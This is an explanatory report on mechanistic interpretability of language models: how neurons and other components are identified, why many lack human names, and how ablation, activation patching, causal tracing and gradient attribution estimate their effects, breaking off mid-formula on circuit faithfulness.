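# Identifying and naming the parts of a language model that match no known human concept

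## What the parts of a language model are, and what it means for one to have no name

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nobody writes the procedure it follows. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, so the developers have a working system without knowing its internal steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps by taking a trained model apart and testing ideas about what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for doing this, including monitoring a system for signs of dangerous behaviour, predicting how it will act in unfamiliar situations, and extracting knowledge that the model has and people lack.

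Some parts of a language model match a familiar idea. For instance, researchers have found single units that respond to Python code. Many other parts match nothing that anyone had thought to look for. The first difficulty is defining "match nothing", which depends on what the parts are and how they work.

### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model looks up a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. A few dozen layers follow, and each layer reads the current vector and adds to it.

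A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the residual stream vector at each of these positions by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the vector at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers from the vector at that position and adds a combination of them back to that vector.

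After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Since every block contributes by addition, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, the logits split neatly. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

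logits = (token vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding

One can therefore compute how much a single head directly raised the score of "Paris". The sum does not show the head's indirect effect, which comes from how its output changed the computations of every later layer.

Here, a component is any part of a language model that a researcher can single out and intervene on: an attention head, a direction in activation space, a piece of the weights, or a neuron, which is one of the intermediate numbers in an MLP block. Most of the argument about names concerns neurons.

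### What one neuron computes

The older kind of neuron is simple enough to compute by hand. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results gives 0.666. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function, which in this example replaces negative numbers with zero. Because 0.666 is positive, it is unchanged and becomes the neuron's activation.

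Most recent language models use a gated version, which Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out neuron by neuron. A gated neuron has three vectors of weights. Two of them read from the residual stream vector x: the gate vector g and the up-projection vector u. The third, w, is what the neuron adds to the stream. Each reading is a dot product, a single number that is large when x points the same way as the weight vector. Then

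activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

amount added to the residual stream = activation × w

Swish is the smooth function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and between about −0.28 and 0 when z is negative. So a positive gate reading lets the up reading through, and a negative one nearly shuts it off.

The neuron's output vector w is the same for every text, so the neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of it. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 442,368 such neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*. This website catalogues how the model replies when each neuron is pushed up and then down.

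The individual numbers in the MLP's hidden layer are worth singling out because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. If the layer were just two matrices with nothing in between, one could rotate the intermediate vector in any way, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same outputs with every intermediate number different, so no set of axes would be special. With the nonlinearity in between, rotating before it and unrotating after it no longer cancel out. The hidden layer's axes therefore form what the field calls a privileged basis, which somewhat encourages features to line up with them. The residual stream has no such function applied to each number, so there is no comparable reason to single out its coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes of a privileged basis, and cautions that a privileged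 basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron means something but does not guarantee that it does.

### Two signs, two jobs

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. If the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. If the gate reading is −1 and the up reading is still −3, the activation is about +0.8, because two negatives multiply to a positive.

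These cases can serve different functions. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points almost exactly at the token "again", while its gate and up vectors both point away from it. They recorded the neuron's activations over about 20 million tokens of text and sorted the strongest examples by the signs of the gate and up readings.

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation | What the strongest examples share |
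|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no pattern found |
| positive | negative | negative | next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| negative | positive | negative, small | no pattern found |
| negative | negative | positive, small | "again" is the next token, or would fit |

The last row explains the weights. When the stream already leans towards "again", both readings are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds a little more "again". But this combination accounts for only 17% of the neuron's activations, and its largest value is 1.58, while other combinations reach 3.48 and −5.12. Looking only at the strongest activations would therefore miss the neuron's one easily explained function.

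Much recent work therefore treats each neuron as two units, called neuron poles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. The "again" neuron suggests that even this division is a bit coarse, since its positive pole includes both the clearest row of the table and a row that shows no pattern.

### Starting from a list, or starting from the part

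The parts to be named are features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a model is thought to represent. Ferrando and colleagues use the term for properties that humans can interpret, which would make a feature without a human name a contradiction. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and worked with one that doesn't depend on human understanding, in which a feature is roughly a property that a large enough network would have a dedicated neuron for. This report uses the term in that looser sense. It calls a feature human-interpretable if someone can state it briefly in words, and whether a given feature is interpretable has to be investigated.

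Researchers often assume that features correspond to directions. In the classic example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. A neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along an axis.

There are two ways to connect features with components. The first starts from a list, such as the parts of speech. A researcher labels a few thousand words as nouns, verbs and so on, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new words, the activations carry the information, and a linear probe also yields a direction for it. Sharkey and colleagues point to two limits. A probe can find only what somebody has already defined well enough to label, and it detects correlation, so the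 activations may contain information that the model never uses.

The list can also have the wrong level of detail. Feucht and Bau describe a worry from earlier work on probing that a small model might have one feature for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "capitals" would succeed on the larger model but misdescribe how that model represents them.

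The alternative is to start with a component and try to work out what it is. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering, and they argue for it because models don't necessarily solve problems the way people do. Since this method doesn't start from a list of known concepts, researchers regularly find components they have no name for.

### Having no name

"No name" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

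Sometimes no hypothesis fits. In the top row of the table above, the "again" neuron activates most strongly on "door", where the next word is "often", and second most strongly on the end of "volcanoes", where the next word is "body". Gerstner and Schütze could see nothing in common between the two. This was once the usual outcome. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata recounts a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis. But whether a rater can form one depends partly on the rater and the tools. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in a modern model have one main job, though others dispute that figure.

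In other cases, several unrelated hypotheses fit the same component. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The description "cat faces and car fronts" lists the two but gives no reason why they belong together and no way to predict a third. Researchers call such a component polysemantic.

Whether a component seems to match a known human concept can depend on whether one looks at the text that activates it or at its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron's activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector and pushes the model towards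 the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates had not mentioned John. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude more generally that whether a neuron is called polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single concept, and they prefer to sort neurons by the computations they take part in.

Finally, a component may have a perfectly definite role inside the computation and no counterpart in the text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. A person would add and carry. The model had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. In outline, it turns each number into an angle, represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines these with the school identity

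cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

to get the angle of the sum. A component that carries one of those cosines is doing something exact and necessary. Yet nobody drawing up a list of number concepts (even, prime, greater than fifty) would have put "cosine of this number at the seventh frequency" on it. Language models have their own cases, such as neurons that adjust how confident a prediction is without favouring any particular word. Here a good description exists, but it is a description of a mechanism, and reading the passages that activate the component is a poor way to arrive at it.

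### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular.

A space of several thousand dimensions can hold far more directions than dimensions, with every pair still within a few degrees of a right angle. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, features stored this way interfere, and activating one looks like slightly activating many others. Elhage and colleagues argued that this interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning seldom active, because two of them are rarely active at the same time. They tested this on a toy network that compressed 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and was trained to reconstruct all 20. A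 purely linear version kept only the 5 most important features, and so did a version with a nonlinear function at the output when the features were almost always present. As the features became sparser, the nonlinear version began to represent extra ones, at first by pointing two of them in exactly opposite directions.

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to represent several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity. The reverse does not hold, as the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, drawing on the glossary of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. If a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features and look polysemantic. Nothing is in superposition, though, and a simple rotation separates the features completely.

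The toy network shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of the mess in real models it explains. Cammarata, who helped to find the circuit that first introduced the idea, now thinks he misread it. He retrained the same image model, InceptionV1, with newer architectural tricks but the same size and data, and reports that its last layer went from almost no interpretable neurons to 99% or more. If the same number of neurons was enough, a shortage of neurons cannot have been the whole problem. He suggests that neurons grow offshoots during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the InceptionV1 result comes from an image model, not a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position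 in between, and expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much noise.

The question matters in practice because superposition was the main reason researchers stopped studying neurons directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Researchers then try to name those directions instead of the neurons.

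### Locating and naming

Ferrando and colleagues divide the field's methods into those that locate the components responsible for a prediction and those that decode what a component represents. Either kind can succeed without the other. A researcher can switch off a neuron and see the right answer disappear without knowing what the neuron represents, and a probe can label a direction that the model never uses. Even a small model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so few people would want to study one without some evidence that it affects the model's output. Researchers therefore have to establish separately whether an unnamed component matters to what the model does and, if so, what the component does.

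## Experiments that switch components off or swap their activity

The most direct way to test whether a component matters is to change its activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. Language models suit this kind of experiment unusually well because, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, researchers know every connection in the network, can read all its activations at once, and can intervene as often as they like.

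Ferrando and colleagues describe these experiments in the "do" notation of causal inference. If f(x) is the measured output on input x, and c is the component, then

effect of the intervention = f(x | do(c = h)) − f(x)

Here, do(c = h) means that the researcher replaces the activation of c with h and lets every later step run as usual. The result depends heavily on the choice of h.

### What to put in the component's place

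Zero ablation sets the activation h to zero. The method is simple, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is not a special value for most activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on English text and 6 on French text. Later layers may depend on getting at least 5, so zeroing the neuron could ruin the output on every text, even though its activation only distinguishes French from English.

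Mean ablation sets h to the component's average activation over a dataset, perhaps 5.1 in this case, which keeps the constant part and removes the variation. Resample ablation sets h to the component's activation on a different input, x′. If x is French and x′ is English, the activation drops from 6 to 5, and the experiment tests only the effect of that difference.

In resample ablation, the choice of x′ determines which components the experiment reveals. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Activations from an Italian version of the prompt reveal the components that track the language. Activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal those that deal with the landmark. The experiment misses any component that treats x and x′ alike. For example, prompts about Angela Merkel leading Germany and Joe Biden leading America won't reveal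 a component that handles political leaders in general.

### Damaging a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

Activation patching means copying a component's activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. There are two directions. Let x be the clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and x′ the corrupted one. Writing c(x) for the component's activation on x, the patched outputs are

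damaging a clean run ("noising"): f(x | do(c = c(x′)))

repairing a corrupted run ("denoising"): f(x′ | do(c = c(x)))

Damaging a clean run is the same operation as resample ablation. For the output, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". For repairs they rescale it:

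recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Probabilities are less suitable because they can hide components that work against the right answer. When "Paris" already has a probability near zero, such a component can hardly lower it further.

One might expect the two directions to give the same answer, but a network with just two neurons, a and b, is enough to show that they don't. Let its output be

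y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

with a = b = 1 on the clean input and a = b = 0 on the counterfactual. On the clean input y is 1 − max(0, −1) = 1, and on the counterfactual it is 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. Now remove a from the clean run by setting it to 0. The output is 1 − max(0, 0), which is still 1. Removing b instead gives the same result, and only removing both brings y down to 0. Yet if one starts from the counterfactual and restores either neuron alone, y goes all the way back to 1.

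Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the output needs both neurons, as in y = max(0, a + b − 1).

| State of the neurons | y if either is enough | y if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (clean) | 1 | 1 |
| one is 1, the other 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 0 (counterfactual) | 0 | 0 |

Consider two neurons. Damaging one in an intact model and repairing one in a corrupted model both leave one neuron intact and the other corrupted. The experiments differ only in whether one compares this state with the fully intact model or the fully corrupted one. Damage tests whether a component is necessary when everything else is intact, and repair tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is corrupted. Neither neuron will seem to matter if one damages redundant neurons one at a time, or repairs neurons that depend on each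 other one at a time.

Concluding much from a patch that does nothing is therefore risky. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes a repair experiment and takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. In the AND case that would be wrong, since a is one of the two inputs that the output depends on. Testing components jointly would help, but there are far too many combinations. The 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, for example, form almost 98 billion pairs. Even testing single neurons takes a separate run for each, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients instead.

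Real models show similar redundancy. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Copying one attention head's output from a clean run into a corrupted one gave a recovery of 1.02, so that head was sufficient to restore the answer. Munigety also trained a sparse autoencoder and picked out fifteen learned features that responded to particular names. Ablating one of these features lowered the correct name's lead, which averaged 3.73 logits, by about 0.7. With all fifteen ablated, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts, so the features affected the output but weren't necessary for the answer. Together they accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the model could have represented the names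 elsewhere.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

To separate a component's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later components, let z be the component's normal activation and z′ its new one. Let m stand for the normal activations of all later components, and m′ for the activations they take once z has become z′. Following McGrath and colleagues, with Y for the output,

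total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, because the change also alters what later components compute. Multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect, provided the final rescaling step stays fixed.

The direct and total effects of an ablation can differ greatly. McGrath and colleagues give a toy network whose output is x plus a backup unit that stays at 0 while x has its normal value. If that value is 1 and someone sets x to 0, the backup unit switches to 1. The direct effect is −1, the indirect effect is +1, and the total effect is zero. Ablation alone would make x look useless, even though x supplied the entire output in the normal run.

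Patching a component normally changes the input to everything after it, whereas path patching tests individual connections by letting the change reach only one chosen target. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses a common version on attention heads. In this version, researchers record a clean and a corrupted run, insert a head's corrupted activation into the clean run, and freeze the other heads at their clean values. Any change that remains did not pass through the frozen heads. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish two cases that ordinary patching cannot. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B merely boosts or dampens the result. Path patching can tell these apart because the direct connection from A to the output matters only in the second case.

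They also work through an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Swapping corrupted activations into the clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Swapping clean activations into the corrupted run identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps, while restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing. The neuron is therefore sufficient to restore the answer, even though it normally depends on the head and both words.

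### Causal tracing and the problem of where to edit

The best-known early use of repair on language models was an attempt to find where they store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran it three times on each. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answered "Seattle". In the third, they kept the same noise but restored the activation from the first run at one position and layer. They called this method causal tracing.

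Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the residual stream state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues called this an indirect effect because they treated the subject as the cause and the state as the intermediary. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and tested this by rewriting the weights of one such block so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard benchmark of such edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

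In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing finds the fact, and found little evidence that they do. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at various layers. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

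Edits succeeded almost everywhere, with average scores above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. That can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because the result was similar when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer explained much less of the variance there, 58.5% on average across all conditions, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing may correctly show where information about the fact passes through the model without showing where a change would be most effective. A successful edit to an unnamed component is therefore weak evidence that the component held the original information.

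The traced location also depends partly on how the input is corrupted, which makes it hard to treat as a settled fact about the model. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with another reasonable form of corruption. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one, for example replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise, and the clear peak around layer 16 did not stand out at all with the swap. They don't conclude that the noise results are wrong, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

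### When other components compensate

The backup unit in the toy network has counterparts in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John and Mary. Certain attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name started doing so.

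Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had led the model to develop backup components that compensate for missing ones. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated each layer's attention or MLP block in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its activations with those from other prompts. In one example, when they ablated the attention block at layer 18, the attention block at layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect.

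Part of the compensation came from some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the model's top answer. They lowered it less once an earlier attention block had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An ablation in these layers can therefore understate a component's normal contribution by a factor of about three, though the remaining 30% is often large enough to notice. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much the rest of the model compensated.

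McGrath and colleagues speculate that models learn to repair damage that never happens in normal use because training itself occasionally breaks components, but they did not test this. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some compensation may be a side effect of ordinary processing. In five of the seven families of open models it examined, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added to the residual stream, even without any intervention. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When a layer's contribution was removed, the next layer tended to add something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model.

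A layer that always adjusts to its predecessor would look like a repair mechanism whenever someone ablates that predecessor. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the restoration that follows may have a separate cause. Their explanation also can't cover every case, because Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the layer-by-layer corrections.

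### Activations outside their normal range

We can learn about a model's normal behaviour from an intervention only if the altered model still works roughly as usual. Zhang and Nanda found signs that adding noise breaks this condition. One early head in GPT-2 small helps with the John and Mary sentences by detecting that a name has appeared twice. Adding noise to the repeated name largely removed the head's usual attention pattern, and the head then received patching scores that implied it was harmful. They recommend swapping in another ordinary token instead, which at least keeps the input natural in both runs.

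Mixing activity from two natural runs can still produce an unnatural combination. In the two-neuron network, the clean input gives (1, 1) and the counterfactual gives (0, 0). Every experiment on a single neuron creates (1, 0) or (0, 1), which neither input produces. The formula does make the neurons redundant, but that redundancy only matters when one neuron is on and the other is off, which never happens if they always switch together.

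Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching is nearly certain to create some activations the model would not normally produce. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, the same thing happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention, and in each the altered activations differed from natural ones.

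An intervention that pushes activations outside their normal range can be harmless. If later weights don't respond to the direction of the shift, the shift doesn't change the output. The shift is a problem when it activates a pathway that plays no part in normal processing, because the output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues note that whether a shift is harmful depends on what one wants to claim. As a partial remedy for interventions that involve training, they add a penalty for moving away from natural activations. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, this penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. It does not help with plain ablation, which involves no training.

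### Directions that do more than the whole

The problem of hidden pathways is sharpest when researchers search for a direction to patch. To patch a direction v of length 1, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along v:

new activation = target − (target · v) v + (source · v) v

where "source" and "target" are the activations from the two runs. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can create an illusion by activating a dormant pathway.

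For example, let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose later layers use q but not p. Suppose also that the source and target activations differ only along p, where the source is larger by 2. Patching the whole activation adds 2p, which has no effect on the output. Patching only along v = (p + q)/√2 adds the component of 2p along v, which is √2 × v = p + q. This moves the activation by 1 along q, so the output changes. This makes v appear to carry the information that separates the inputs, even though they differ only along p, which later layers don't use.

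Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain such cases in general. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up, at least approximately for small changes, to the effect of patching the full activation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the full activation only if patching the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, the other part is (p − q)/√2. Patching it adds p − q, which moves the activation by −1 along q and cancels the effect of the first patch.

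Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen answer, and the usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On movie reviews in a small Qwen model, patching the entire final state had exactly the same effect as replacing the input, while patching a single trained direction had three times that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state for comparison. They also note that another group disputes whether Makelov and colleagues' original case involved a dormant pathway.

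*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching results mainly on the grounds that it chooses subspaces to be as independent of one another as possible, rather than to have large effects, and that it patches in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise. Independence would rule out the example above, where the values along (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 always rise and fall together. Working in the residual stream seems to offer less protection. Tanyel and Ayvaz also worked there, and at most of the places they tested, patching directions trained for a large effect still had more effect than patching the whole state. Individual neurons are safer in this respect, since the architecture fixes their directions and nobody has searched for the direction with the largest effect.

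### What remains unknown after an intervention

A careful intervention can show that a component matters for the inputs, replacement and output measure used, but not what the component does. In the imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit, patching shows that the neuron is necessary for "Prize" when the alternative is random words. Patching would give the same result if the neuron responded to the names of awards in general, or to any phrase that "Prize" often follows.

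To narrow this down, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest further patches that replace only "Nobel" or only "Peace", to see which component depends on which word. But each new pair of prompts tests a distinction that somebody has thought of, so a researcher may find that a component matters on many pairs without finding what those pairs have in common. Sometimes the common factor may not be in the text. McGrath and colleagues suspect this is true for the late MLP blocks that push down the model's top answer, because those blocks respond to what the model is about to predict.

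## Estimating the effect of every component with gradients

Intervening on components one at a time takes a run of the model, or forward pass, for each, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Testing every combination is infeasible. Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026) that n components have 2^n subsets, and a complete account of how the components interact would need a forward pass for each subset. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, which already gives 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, subsets. Gradients can estimate each component's effect with much less computation, so researchers can save interventions for a short list of promising components.

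### Extending the slope

Let M(a) be the measured output, such as a logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a. If a changes by δ, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). The gradient dM/da is the slope of M at a, meaning the change in output per unit of a very small change in a. Attribution patching assumes that this slope stays the same over the whole distance:

estimated effect = δ × dM/da

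Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one, so δ is −2. If the slope is 0.4, patching the neuron lowers the output by an estimated 0.8.

The method takes little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the slope for every activation in the model in one pass backwards from the output. Computing the values of δ takes two forward passes, one on each input. Arora, Acharya and colleagues note that the formula is the same as that of input times gradient, a 2017 method that interpretability researchers later rediscovered and renamed.

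In the two-neuron network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), either neuron alone is enough to make y equal 1, and the neurons' scores depend on the input at which one measures the slope. At the clean input, where a = b = 1, the expression 1 − a − b is −1, so small changes to a or b leave y at 1 and both slopes are 0. At the counterfactual, where a = b = 0, the expression is 1 and y rises as fast as a or b, so both slopes are 1. Each activation differs by 1 between the two inputs, so each neuron's score is 0 with the slope from the clean input and 1 with the slope from the counterfactual.

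Both answers match the real effects of damaging and restoring a single neuron. But neither divides the credit sensibly, because the scores add up to either 0 or 2, while the output differs by 1 between the two inputs.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole route from one input to the other. If x is the list of activations on the clean input, x′ the same list for the baseline, and F the output, then

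score of component i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

In the two-neuron network, both activations rise together from 0 to 1. The output's slope with respect to each neuron is 1 until the halfway point, where a + b reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each slope averages 0.5, so each neuron scores 0.5 and the total is 1, which equals the change in the output.

The scores always add up to the full change in output, F(x) − F(x′), because both equal the same average. At any point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all i. Averaging this rate over the line gives both the full change and the sum of the scores. This property is called conservation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for scoring a model's inputs, but circuit researchers use that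 word for something else.

Scores that satisfy conservation don't necessarily predict the result of any particular experiment. No single-neuron intervention on this network has an effect of 0.5. The scores are also the same for y = max(0, a + b − 1), which requires both neurons. Its slopes are 0 for the first half of the route and 1 for the second, so each neuron again scores 0.5.

The result also depends on moving both neurons together. If a moves alone while b stays at its clean value of 1, the slope is 0 throughout and a scores 0, exactly as in the damage experiment. This matters in practice because, as Arora, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the original method scored only inputs, and researchers have since extended it to internal components in several ways that don't necessarily keep its original properties. The average also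 takes a lot of computation, because researchers approximate it with perhaps 5 to 30 points along the line, and each point needs its own backward pass.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, gets conservation from a single backward pass. It swaps the model's nonlinear steps for simpler ones that give the same result on the current input, and then computes gradients through this replacement. For a model with gated neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues use four rules:

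- **Normaliser.** Before each block, the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Swish.** RelP treats the sigmoid, the factor 1 / (1 + e^−z) by which Swish multiplies z, as a constant.
- **Attention.** RelP treats the weights that a head gives to earlier positions as constants, so gradients flow only through the vectors that the head copies.
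- **Products.** RelP halves the gradient that flows through the product of a gated neuron's two readings.

Under the first three rules, every step except the product multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. For example, if f = 3p + 2q, input times gradient gives 3p and 2q, which add up to f.

The product needs the fourth rule. Suppose a neuron has a gate reading of 2 and an up reading of −3. The sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × (−3) = −5.28. The slope for the gate reading is 0.88 × (−3) = −2.64, and multiplying it by 2 gives −5.28. The slope for the up reading is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and multiplying it by −3 also gives −5.28. The two scores add up to twice the activation because each reading gets full credit for a result they produce together. Halving the scores keeps them from doubling every time a path goes through a gated neuron.

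Arora, Wu and colleagues prove conservation for scores measured from zero. When scores are measured from a counterfactual input, their total can be wrong because the constants come only from the original input. Conservation also holds for a full cross-section of the network, such as the residual stream at all positions after a given layer. The neurons of one layer are not a full cross-section, because part of the signal bypasses them.

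Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it also leaves out any effect a component has by changing which earlier words a head attends to.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A ranking of components becomes a proposed circuit once someone decides how many to keep. To test a circuit C, Arora, Wu and colleagues use mean ablation and two scores. Let m(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, m(not C) the average when C itself is ablated, m(all) the value for the intact model, and m(none) the value with everything ablated. Then

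faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

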